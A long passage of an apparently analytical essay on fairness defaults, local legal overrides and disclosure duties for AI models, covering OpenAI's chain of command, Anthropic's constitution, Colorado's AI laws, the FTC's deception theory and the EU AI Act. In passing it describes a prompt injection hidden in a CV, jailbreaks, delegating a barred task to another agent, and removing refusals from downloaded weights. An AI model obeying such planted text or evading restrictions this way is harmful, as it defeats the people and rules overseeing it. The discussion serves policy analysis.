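The revision also adds a default to follow relevant social norms, which could have the opposite effect. For example, if local landlords commonly ask tenants about their religion, it may be unclear whether that counts as a relevant norm. A sensible reading would exclude customs that disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, and the provider could remove the ambiguity by stating that limit in the default.

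Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed that the new version puts more emphasis at root level on preventing violations of "applicable laws". For a model used in many countries, the hard part is deciding which laws apply. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the two identical proofs, which dates from the earlier version, has the same weakness. An example in which a British employer must choose between two equally qualified candidates would teach a model more about fairness.

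OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties. A deployer therefore can't assume that a ranking is lawful just because the model followed its default.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. The constitution relies more on explanation and judgement than OpenAI's equivalent document does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap.

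The constitution lists people's equal and fair treatment among the many values Claude should weigh, alongside others such as autonomy and the rule of law, without ranking them. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to favour cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. On contested political topics, Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion. This approach combines a default of setting out different positions with an appeal to shared values.

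Anthropic sets a firmer rule for deployers, which it calls operators. Claude should not help them discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics, even if they instruct it to. The constitution doesn't specify which country's law applies. Under American law, the rule would normally cover a letting agency's chatbot that turned users away because of their religion, but the same conduct might be legal in India.

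The rule also protects "users", and the people a model ranks often aren't users. In the tenant example, the agent is the user, but the twenty tenants are the ones who could be harmed. Anthropic separately asks Claude to avoid harming third parties, which gives the tenants some protection, but that protection depends on a judgement about harm instead of a definite prohibition. Deployers often use models to assess people who aren't part of the conversation, so the provider should state explicitly that the rule covers them.

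Both companies leave the choice of law almost entirely to the model's judgement. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs, even though developers around the world now publish them. A one-sentence rule from conflict-of-laws doctrine, such as using the law of the place of work, would fill part of the gap.

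### Separate defaults for opinions and decisions

No single candidate suits both requests. For opinions, the best default is to set out the differing rules, with human rights law as the minimum. The manager can compare the positions, ask a follow-up question or reject the answer, and a mistake is fairly easy to notice.

Decisions about people call for more caution. A tenant who loses a flat because of a model's ranking can't see the ranking or contest it, and a letting company may repeat the same error thousands of times. The safer default is to give no weight to protected characteristics unless the deployer states where the decision takes effect and which local rule permits or requires something else. The model should tell the deployer when it applies this default, so that the deployer notices if a local rule is missing. A distinction that is plainly necessary for the task, such as an age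 limit for a service, can be an exception.

Ignoring group membership is itself a contested idea of fairness. It resembles current American enforcement policy much more than South African law, so the objection to using the provider's home law partly applies here too. It also doesn't remove indirect discrimination.

The best reply is that a wrong default is easier to notice and correct if it leaves preferences out. An employer in Johannesburg who gets a ranking without the preference can supply the location and the plan before appointing anyone. If the default were to apply preferences, an employer in Chicago and the candidates who lost out might never learn that the model had used them. This reply works only if the employer in Johannesburg can change the default, so the provider should not make it a fixed limit, which no deployer or user may change.

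The manager's question falls between the two kinds of default. If the manager asks it in general terms, the model can explain the American, British and South African positions. If the message includes the CVs of one man and one woman, the model should ask where the job is and whether the employer has a plan before it recommends either candidate.

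## Building local overrides and the limits on them

The employer in Johannesburg can change the default only if someone has built a way to do it. Engineers can add a local override at several points between the model's training and the answer a recruiter reads.

### Six layers

The table compares the layers, assuming that the provider runs the model on its own servers. The costs and times are rough.

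| Layer | What it can change | Precision | Cost | How people evade it | Time to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a local version | Language, habits, what the model refuses | Low, because the change can spread to unrelated answers | High | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a restriction), or a different model | Minutes if the provider kept the old version, otherwise weeks |
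| Provider's instructions | Anything the model can do from a description | Fairly high if the location is right | Low | Jailbreaks | Minutes |
| Deployer's instructions | How one company's tasks work | Highest, because the deployer knows where the job is | Low, but every deployer repeats the work | The deployer can delete them | Minutes for one deployer, much longer for all of them |
| Retrieved legal text | Which rules the model consults | High if the country and date are right | Moderate, mostly upkeep | Planted or outdated documents | Minutes |
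| Output filter | Whether a finished answer gets through | High for particular words, low for reasons | Low to moderate | Rewording, or another language | Minutes |
| Withholding a feature | Whether anyone in the country can use a function | Low, because lawful uses disappear too | Lost revenue and lost usefulness | Hiding one's location, or a rival's model | Minutes |

Further training changes a model most deeply. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI adjusts finished models for local markets because retraining them from scratch would cost too much. For example, it adjusts a model to make better use of the local dialect already in its training data.

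Training a local version of a model works less well for a hiring rule than for a dialect. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers still have limited insight into how development choices affect fairness later. A provider that trained South African preferences into a local version could not be sure what else it had changed.

Training a model to ignore group membership also has a drawback. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) measures whether a model can treat groups differently and whether it does so only where the context calls for it. Across ten models, it found that common methods of reducing bias can worsen performance on this kind of task. A model with a strict default may therefore apply a lawful preference badly even when the deployer's instructions are clear.

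Filters can block too much. One that blocks any answer mentioning race would also block the equity report that a large South African employer has to file.

Withholding a feature is the surest way to stop a model from doing something, but people can often get around it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until late April. Many Italians turned to virtual private networks, which make a device appear to be in another country.

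Instructions and retrieved text are the best starting point for most fairness rules, because staff can read, correct and remove them the same day. If a rule bans particular questions, a filter can also block them. If the model still breaks the rule too often, the provider can switch off applicant ranking in the country where the rule applies and leave the rest of the product running.

### An order of precedence

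Instructions from several layers can reach the model at once, so it needs an order for resolving conflicts between them. A workable one has five steps:

1. Apply the fixed limits. No law, deployer or user can authorise the model to help a government find members of a minority in order to persecute them.
2. Apply binding local rules that cover the task and pass a legitimacy check.
3. Follow the deployer's settings within those rules.
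4. Follow the user's preferences within the deployer's settings.
5. Use the defaults for anything still open.

For a vacancy in Johannesburg, no fixed limit prevents the model from following an employment equity plan. South African law requires the employer to take measures but leaves it some choice, and at step 3 the model applies the choice set out in the employer's plan. If the recruiter asks the model to drop everyone over 50, step 2 blocks the request, because the Act prohibits unfair age discrimination and nothing about the job justifies an age limit. The plan has no rule for applicants who haven't stated their race, so the default applies and the model doesn't guess their race from their names.

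The order also has to distinguish laws that require something from laws that permit it, because a permission should only limit the options from which the deployer chooses. British law, for example, permits employers to prefer an equally qualified woman. If the provider entered that permission as a requirement at step 2, the model would impose the preference on employers who had decided against it.

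The applicant is neither the deployer nor the user, so she has no step of her own, and only the fixed limits and the local rules reliably protect her.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI already uses an order much like this one, which it calls the chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions at five levels:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
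- System rules come from OpenAI too, but it can vary them by product or by type of user.
- Developer instructions come from companies that build on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override.

To decide which instructions to follow, the model first collects all that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that look like mistakes.

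The duty to comply with applicable law, including local law, is a system rule, so it ranks below the root rules and above developer instructions. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at the system level. So when an employer tells the model what South African law requires, the statement has only a developer's authority, unless the model already knows the law or OpenAI has supplied it.

OpenAI gives the developer's and the user's locations as examples of what determines the applicable law. For the Texas recruiter filling a job in Denver, both locations could be Texas. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the model could still consider the place of work, but nothing in the passage prompts it to.

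Text that the model retrieves has no authority by default. If a deployer connects a legal database, the model treats the statutes in it as information, and someone with authority still has to tell the model to follow them. This precaution is sensible because an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV claiming that local law requires the model to rank that CV first.

Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 revision. Under a new passage, models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. A model barred from ranking tenants by religion should therefore not pass the job to another AI agent that will do it.

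### OpenAI's localisation policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) explains how far a version for one country may differ from the rest. OpenAI applies some limits, which it calls red lines, to every deployment, including those it builds with governments. These include bans on "targeted or scaled exclusion", persecution and mass surveillance.

A further limit applies to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect their language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The Model Spec makes an exception for legal compliance, and OpenAI promises to label whatever it leaves out for that reason.

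Tone and balance are hard to separate when the subject is fair treatment. One answer about employment equity might open with the exclusion of black workers under apartheid, and another with a qualified applicant who lost a promotion. Both could contain the same facts in the same number of words, but readers would probably form different impressions.

#### Estonia

The policy's main example is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI says Estonia's education ministry leads the project through the AI Leap Foundation. The project adapts ChatGPT Edu, which reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year in Estonia. OpenAI is also working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study of how AI affects learning among 20,000 students.

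Estonian has only about a million speakers. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the foundation adapts Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Scientists from Estonia and OpenAI developed the product together, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. The product encourages pupils to direct their own learning, because the foundation thinks pupils who rely entirely on the model learn nothing.

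These changes affect how the model teaches, so nobody loses a job or a flat because of them. The government, the schools and the provider also broadly want the same thing. The pilot is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a government and a provider disagree about fairness.

#### The United Arab Emirates

Albergotti's report, published the same day as the policy, describes a more contentious project. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the president's brother, on a version for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were unsettled in February, so the finished product could differ from what the UAE reportedly wanted.

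The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE. Where Emirati law prohibits content, OpenAI planned to adapt the answers and tell users that a restriction applied.

Following a political line sounds incompatible with a rule that protects the balance of facts, but the rule may not cover a version made for a government's own use. OpenAI encourages outside developers, and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow its limits on localisation, but does not require it. A government with its own version could well count as one of these.

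The same gap affects hiring. An employer that builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model is a developer, so the limits on localisation don't bind it. The employer can also replace the model's neutral treatment of moral questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and it complies. Applicants have to rely on the root rules and the usage policies for protection. Since Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged as well, the October revision presumably left this gap open.

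### Who decides whether a local rule is legitimate

Much of the legitimacy check is ordinary legal work that a provider's lawyers can do with local help. They have to find out whether the rule is in force, binds this deployer, covers this task, and requires the behaviour or merely allows it. They are less well placed to decide whether a model should follow a valid law that falls below the human rights minimum.

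OpenAI doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that decided which of the world's statutes were worth obeying would be in much the same position, which is a good reason to be wary of that role.

Companies also have conflicts of interest. An investment firm that G42 backs bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote that Emirati money might be crucial to OpenAI's attempt to raise another $50 billion. Even if OpenAI judged an Emirati law entirely on its merits, outsiders would have reason to doubt that it had.

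But a company that skips the check is also making a moral choice to carry out any law that a government validly passes. OpenAI's red lines already rule out following some laws, such as one ordering persecution. In practice, a company has to decide how much of the judgement it can hand to others.

Several kinds of outside body could take part. Meta's Oversight Board has ruled on the company's content decisions since January 2021, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, arranges independent assessments of how technology companies respond to government demands that affect free expression and privacy. National human rights commissions know the local law and the people it affects, but they tend to be weakest where outside review is most needed. United Nations committees have the clearest mandate because they interpret treaties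 that governments agreed to, but their decisions take years.

A provider could combine these by presuming that a valid law is legitimate, much as the Strasbourg court presumed in *Bosphorus* that equivalent protection was adequate. If a court or treaty committee had found that the law, or a very similar one, violated human rights, the provider would refer it to an outside panel, which would publish its reasons. This would keep the provider's own opinions mostly out of the decision, but it would work slowly for new laws. The provider could withhold the affected function until the panel decided.

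### When the law demands discrimination

Some laws order employers to treat people unequally, and they don't all deserve the same response. The UAE requires private companies with 50 or more employees to raise the share of Emirati citizens in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year. The UN convention on racial discrimination doesn't apply to distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and many governments favour their own citizens in some jobs. A provider can reasonably let its model apply such a rule, but only to the companies and jobs the rule covers.

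Russia's list of jobs closed to women is a much harder case. In 2012 a shipping company in Samara refused to hire Svetlana Medvedeva, a qualified navigation officer, to steer one of its boats because the job was one of 456 that the government considered too heavy or dangerous for women. In 2016 the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Russia had violated her rights. Russia replaced the list with one of about 100 jobs in January 2021. Women can now drive trucks and trains, but much underground mining remains closed to them.

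Suppose a Russian mining company tells a model to leave women off a shortlist for one of these jobs. The provider has three options.

If the model complies, the employer stays within the law and the provider avoids a dispute. But the model then instantly applies to every applicant a kind of rule that the UN committee has condemned. It may also apply the rule too widely, because the list is aimed at workplaces with harmful conditions. An employer that makes a job safe may be able to hire women for it, but won't learn of that option from a model that simply removes them.

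If the provider refuses only this function, the model ranks everyone on their qualifications and tells the employer that it has not applied the exclusion. The employer can still remove the women by hand, so an individual applicant may be no better off. But the provider isn't making exclusion easier, and the employer sees which qualified women it is rejecting. The refusal probably breaks no law in most cases, because the restriction covers whom a company employs, not how software orders a list.

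If the provider leaves the country, it takes no part in the exclusion. But everyone there loses the model, including a woman who might have used it to draft a complaint, and the mining company can switch to a competitor's model.

In most cases like this, refusing the one function is the best option. Leaving the jurisdiction becomes more reasonable when the provider can't separate the objectionable function from the rest of the service, for instance if a law required every AI service to report users who seem to be gay. To stay, the provider would have to break the law or inform on its users.

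OpenAI's published rules don't clearly settle the mining example. OpenAI's root-level fairness rule makes an exception for what the law requires, so it might not apply here even though it ranks above local law. The red line against "targeted or scaled exclusion" has no such exception, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether a statutory ban on hiring women would count as that kind of exclusion.

### How overrides fail

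An override can affect people it wasn't meant for. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, Microsoft's search engine Bing showed no images for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks. China censors such pictures, but they were also missing for users in the United States and Europe. Microsoft blamed "accidental human error".

Small countries are especially prone to this because they account for a small share of requests. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 hiring requests, of which 2,000 concern jobs in South Africa. Its system recognises 98% of those and mistakes 0.5% of the others for South African ones. It applies the override to 1,960 of the right requests and 490 of the wrong ones, so a fifth of the rankings that use South African preferences are for jobs somewhere else. A provider that looked only at the 0.5% error rate would badly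 underestimate the problem.

An override can also apply to the right people but the wrong tasks. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers who were black or Asian. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and said it had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It stopped Gemini from generating any images of people while it worked on a fix. A hiring preference needs a similar limit on the tasks it covers, or a model might apply it to redundancies or pay as well.

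#### Restrictions in downloadable weights

When a company trains a local rule into a model and publishes the weights, the rule goes with them. China requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and people who ran it on their own computers abroad found that it still avoided questions about Tiananmen Square or repeated the government's position. The Chinese requirement applies to services offered in China, so no law required the model to respond this way for someone running it in Chicago.

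With some effort, users can remove such restrictions from a downloadable model by changing its weights, even if the developer meant the limits to be fixed. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 further trained to answer the questions the original avoided. But a letting agency could use the same method to remove a model's refusal to rank tenants by religion.

A provider can put local restrictions in the instructions that accompany each request rather than in the model's weights. People who download the model then don't inherit another country's rules, but they get their own country's protections only if they add them.

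#### Overrides that outlive the law

Rules tend to stay in use after the law behind them is no longer valid. In March 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which criminalised "grossly offensive" messages. Police kept opening cases under it for years. In 2021 the court heard that 745 cases were still pending in 11 states. The government's lawyer explained that printed copies of the Act still contained the section and mentioned the ruling only in a footnote, which a police officer might not read.

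A model could make the same mistake. A filter built from the Russian list in 2020 and never updated would still exclude women from about 350 kinds of job that the government has since opened to them. The companies using it might not notice, because they would never see the women's applications.

An expiry date, after which an override stops working unless someone renews it, suits overrides that make the model treat people unequally, since the model would return to ignoring group membership. It's riskier for protections. If an instruction not to ask applicants about pregnancy lapsed because an employee was on holiday, the model might start asking. For protections, the system should alert staff on the review date and keep the instruction in force until somebody decides.

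#### Incompatible settings

Deployers can also combine instructions that are reasonable separately but conflict when used together. Suppose the Chicago headquarters adds "give no weight to race or sex" to every request, and the Johannesburg office adds "apply our employment equity plan". Both are developer instructions, and under OpenAI's chain of command a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level. The ranking could therefore depend on the order in which the company's software sends the two instructions. If the recruitment software's supplier also filters out any mention of race, the recruiter won't see an explanation of either result.

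Restoring old instructions can cause problems. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including some that praised Hitler. xAI traced the posts to a software update that had put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to disregard its core values in some circumstances.

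No company can check every combination of settings by hand, because ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations. Those ten settings form only 45 pairs, though, and checking the pairs would catch the clash between Chicago and Johannesburg, but could miss conflicts that need three settings at once. It would also help to make one person responsible for all the instructions that apply to a vacancy, and to have the system stop when two instructions at the same level contradict each other, instead of following whichever came last.

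## Telling users and regulators what has been changed

An override can mislead people who don't know about it, even when it works as intended. A recruiter who asks a model for the ten best applicants will assume that the list follows the criteria in the request. The recruiter and several people who never see the list need to know if the system dropped one of those criteria to obey a local rule.

| Who | What they need to know | When |
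|---|---|---|
| User | How this answer differs from the request, and which rule caused the change | With the answer |
| Person judged | That a model helped to decide, what information it used, and how to challenge the result | Before the decision, and again if it goes against them |
| Deployer | Which country's rules the model assumes, which settings can change, and what the last update altered | Before using the model, and at each update |
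| Regulator | How often each override took effect, in which cases, and under which version | On request, sometimes years later |

Deployers' need for this information is the easiest to overlook. An employer in Johannesburg can't replace a model's default of ignoring race unless it knows the default exists.

The fullest debate about what companies must disclose is in the United States, where it began with a Colorado law aimed mainly at preventing discrimination.

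### Colorado's two acts

In May 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first American law to place broad duties on companies that develop or use high-risk AI. It required them to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included disparate impact as well as worse treatment of individuals. Companies that used these systems also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system every year. The act exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

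According to the complaint that xAI (2026) later filed, the state's governor, attorney general and several members of Congress asked legislators in May 2025 to delay the act until January 2027. The legislature postponed it only to June 30, 2026.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that it trains its model to seek "objective truth" and to present facts plainly, whatever their political effect, and that the act would interfere with this. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department filed its own complaint under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* summarises. The claim resembles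 the later opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, in which avoiding unequal results can itself amount to treating people unequally.

On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of all three parties. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet asked for that injunction.

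The legislature then replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the annual assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The remaining duties are mostly to inform people, and include the 30-day explanation and the human review that a rejected applicant can request.

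The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires developers to give deployers documents that cover a system's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for human review. Developers must also tell deployers about material updates. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. The act also lets people see the personal data that the system used and correct mistakes in it.

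The notice before a decision can be quite weak, since a prominent public notice accessible through a link is enough. The requirements for human review are stronger. According to Marmor and colleagues, the reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and may not simply rely on the system's output.

If a decision breaks Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, the act divides the fault between the developer and the deployer. It protects the developer when the deployer uses a system for a purpose the developer never marketed it for, and it voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

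The lawsuit continued after the act it challenged was repealed. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, described the case as ongoing on June 1. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the case and the suspension of enforcement were both continuing, and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on rules for the new act on October 26. A challenge to a repealed duty would normally become moot, although xAI could amend its complaint to challenge the new act. The April order concerned the 2024 act, so a company would be taking a risk if it relied on that order after January 1.

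### The FTC's theory of deception

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which named Colorado's first act as one that might "force AI models to produce false results". The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful outputs. The agency had 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*) but published a proposal on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late.

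Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The fullest summary of how the agency applies this to AI is Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies say or imply that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
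2. Users therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the goals they set, or goals they would expect it to have.
3. A company that steers outputs towards a different goal without saying so misleads them.
4. Steering in order to obey a state law is no defence.

The agency gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations don't count, because they result from technical limits rather than a decision to pursue another goal. The agency also exempts restrictions for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

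Under the FTC's proposal, a company can avoid liability for steering by disclosing it prominently and persistently enough to change what people expect. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and neither is a single notice that the company's advertising later contradicts. The people whose expectations matter include customers and others on whom the company uses the system, such as its employees.

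This standard could affect even a provider that has not considered Colorado's rules. Suppose a provider builds the EU's ban on sex-based insurance prices into its model everywhere, and an insurer in Texas uses that model to set premiums. The insurer would reasonably expect the most accurate estimate of each driver's risk, so under the FTC's theory the provider may be deceiving it. Even if this isn't deception, the provider should tell the insurer about the change, because the insurer could lose money without knowing why.

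### What counts as accurate

The FTC assumes that a model starts with accurate outputs, which a company can then distort. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 counterparts from other states and the District of Columbia, replied that no neutral starting point exists. Developers shape a model when they choose its data, train it and write its instructions, and bias in the data can carry over into the results. On this view, correcting a biased hiring tool makes it more accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes the same point on behalf of low-income consumers.

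The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men more often than women. The men were no better qualified, but they had searched for jobs more aggressively. The algorithm may have accurately predicted who would apply, but that is different from predicting who would do the job well.

Whether a correction improves accuracy depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for a job, and 50 of each would have done it well. Managers hired all the good men but only 30 of the 50 good women. A model that copies the managers perfectly is wrong about 20 women, so it judges performance correctly for 90% of applicants. If the developer corrects it to select the other 20 good women too, it judges performance correctly for every applicant. But the corrected model matches only 90% of the managers' decisions.

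Suppose that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would do the job well, and that the model identifies all of them. If a rule requires it to select 50 of each, it must reject ten men who would do well and accept ten women who would do badly, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 90%.

The second example shows that changes companies make to obey the law can reduce accuracy, although the attorneys general claim that none do. But American disparate-impact law rarely requires anything like the equal numbers in that example, because an employer can defend a selection method that is job-related. South African targets or a statutory share of women on shortlists could come closer to requiring them, though the employer may have good reasons to accept the loss of accuracy.

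Many requests have no single best answer from which a company could deviate. The FTC's former policy director, Sayyed (2026), makes this point about marriage advice in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, which he submitted in a personal capacity. The same is true when a manager asks whether it is fair to prefer a woman for a post. Sayyed would limit the theory to things the agency can check, such as whether a system ignored data it claimed to use. This limit seems right, and the theory would still cover most rankings that a local rule has changed.

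### Objections on speech and selective enforcement

The ACLU distinguishes between the content of a model's answers and how companies use them. It compares deciding how a chatbot discusses affirmative action to a newspaper's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects. Rejecting a job applicant, however, is conduct, and governments have long regulated discriminatory conduct. The ACLU therefore concludes that the FTC may not regulate the balance of a chatbot's answers, but states may regulate hiring tools.

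The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that Colorado's approach burdens speech, but rejects the FTC's remedy. The FTC's earlier cases concerned claims it could check, such as a promise of no hidden fees, whereas "truth-seeking AI companion" is a slogan. Americans also disagree about what a balanced answer looks like, so every answer on race or gender would disappoint somebody. A future commission with different politics could use the same power to push for the opposite kind of answer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, likewise object to the government deciding what is true.

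Cato also gives the less convincing example that Anthropic might be deceiving users when its Fable 5 model passes certain risky questions to a weaker model. The FTC's exemption for cybersecurity would probably cover much of this.

Sayyed identifies a different problem with that exemption. A user whose request fails because of an undisclosed safety rule has been steered away from her goal just as much as one whose answer reflects an undisclosed concern for equity. The agency's examples of wrongful steering all involve equity and similar aims, but it gives no evidence that users expect steering for safety and not for those aims. Sayyed would apply the same test to any hidden goal, asking whether users had a specific expectation and whether the departure from it mattered to them.

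A neutral test would also catch the opposite case, in which a provider sells a model to South African employers without mentioning that it gives no weight to group membership. An employer with an equity plan could be misled by that omission too.

### Whether federal law overrides Colorado's

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described Colorado's law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under implied preemption, federal courts set aside state laws that make it impossible to comply with federal law or that obstruct what Congress intended.

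Sayyed's reply uses the agency's own reasoning that deception is a mismatch between what a company tells people and what its system does. A company can therefore comply with both laws by changing its system to satisfy Colorado and telling users that it has done so. Justice Souter asked essentially the same question about the London reinsurers, and concluded that they could comply with both British and American law.

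Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could respond that laws like Colorado's make hidden steering more likely, because companies under pressure to alter outputs may find it hard to describe the changes fully. This argument had some force against the 2024 act but is much weaker against the new one, which no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination and requires them to explain how their systems contribute to decisions. The agency still objects that companies could be liable for what their customers do, but the new act protects developers from liability for uses they didn't market.

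The attorneys general add that only Congress and the courts can displace state law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. Even a final version would only state how the agency intends to enforce the law, and BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes such statements as normally the least binding form of guidance. Companies may follow the statement anyway, because an investigation is expensive whatever its outcome.

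Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the agency had not published a final version by early September, so a company should check for one before relying on the text. But the disclosure standard is largely independent of the rest of the proposal. Sayyed, who criticises almost everything else in the proposal, considers the disclosure standard faithful to established law.

### OpenAI's labels

OpenAI has promised more than any of these laws require. In its localisation policy of February 2026, it commits to marking legally required omissions in each response and stating what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. It also commits to identifying anything it adds.

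A label on the answer is more useful than a general policy because readers learn about the change while deciding whether to rely on the answer. Twitter's notices about withheld accounts worked similarly. If the label names the type of information affected, readers can also look for it elsewhere.

OpenAI's promise to label content it removes or adds covers only its own consumer products, as do its limits on localisation, so an employer's screening tool doesn't have to carry the labels. A local fairness rule also might not remove or add anything. It could move an applicant from third place to ninth without changing the names on the list. A provider could extend the promise by labelling any change to the criteria, the order or the recommendation.

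### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places disclosure duties on several parties, starting on different dates. Providers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, including its intended tasks and acceptable-use policy. The AI Office can ask for more, including the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from both the documentation duty and the duty to inform companies that build on them.

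A regulator can therefore learn about an assumption that a deployer never hears of. If a provider trains its model to ignore group membership, that is plainly a main design choice and belongs in the file for the AI Office. But the list of information for companies that build on the model doesn't explicitly mention such choices, so a provider might leave this one out.

Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Users cannot learn from this disclosure whether local law affected a particular answer.

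The duties for recruitment systems and other high-risk uses are more demanding, but they don't start until December 2027. Instructions for deployers will have to cover a system's accuracy, its known risks to fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe any changes the provider has planned. Deployers will have to tell applicants that the system is being used and keep its logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

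None of these duties specifically requires anyone to mark an individual answer as altered. They require a description of the system, or an explanation of a decision to the person it affected, so the recruiter who reads the ranking could still miss the change.

### A notice for one altered ranking

Suppose a recruiter is filling a job in Denver in January 2027. She asks a screening system to rank 40 applicants on experience, a written exercise and how recently they graduated. The system leaves out the graduation date, because favouring recent graduates would put older applicants at a disadvantage. This notice could appear directly above the ranking:

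> You asked for recent graduates to rank higher, but the system ignored graduation year because favouring them would disadvantage older applicants, which age discrimination law may forbid for this job in Denver. It applied your other criteria to all 40 applicants. If the job is not in Denver, you can correct the vacancy record and run the ranking again. You can contact the hiring compliance officer to question this change.

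The notice uses the words "may forbid" because American courts disagree about whether job applicants can sue over a neutral criterion that disadvantages older people. Presenting the rule as settled law would mislead the recruiter.

| Standard | Does the notice meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal | Probably, for the recruiter: it is prominent, appears every time and states the change | Applicants never see it |
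| OpenAI's commitment | Yes in substance: it gives the type of change and the reason | Nothing, although the commitment doesn't cover a developer's own product |
| Colorado's act from 2027 | No, because the act is about informing the applicant | A notice before use, an explanation after a rejection, and a route to correction and human review |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, if they applied | Only in small part | Instructions for the deployer, notice to applicants, logs |

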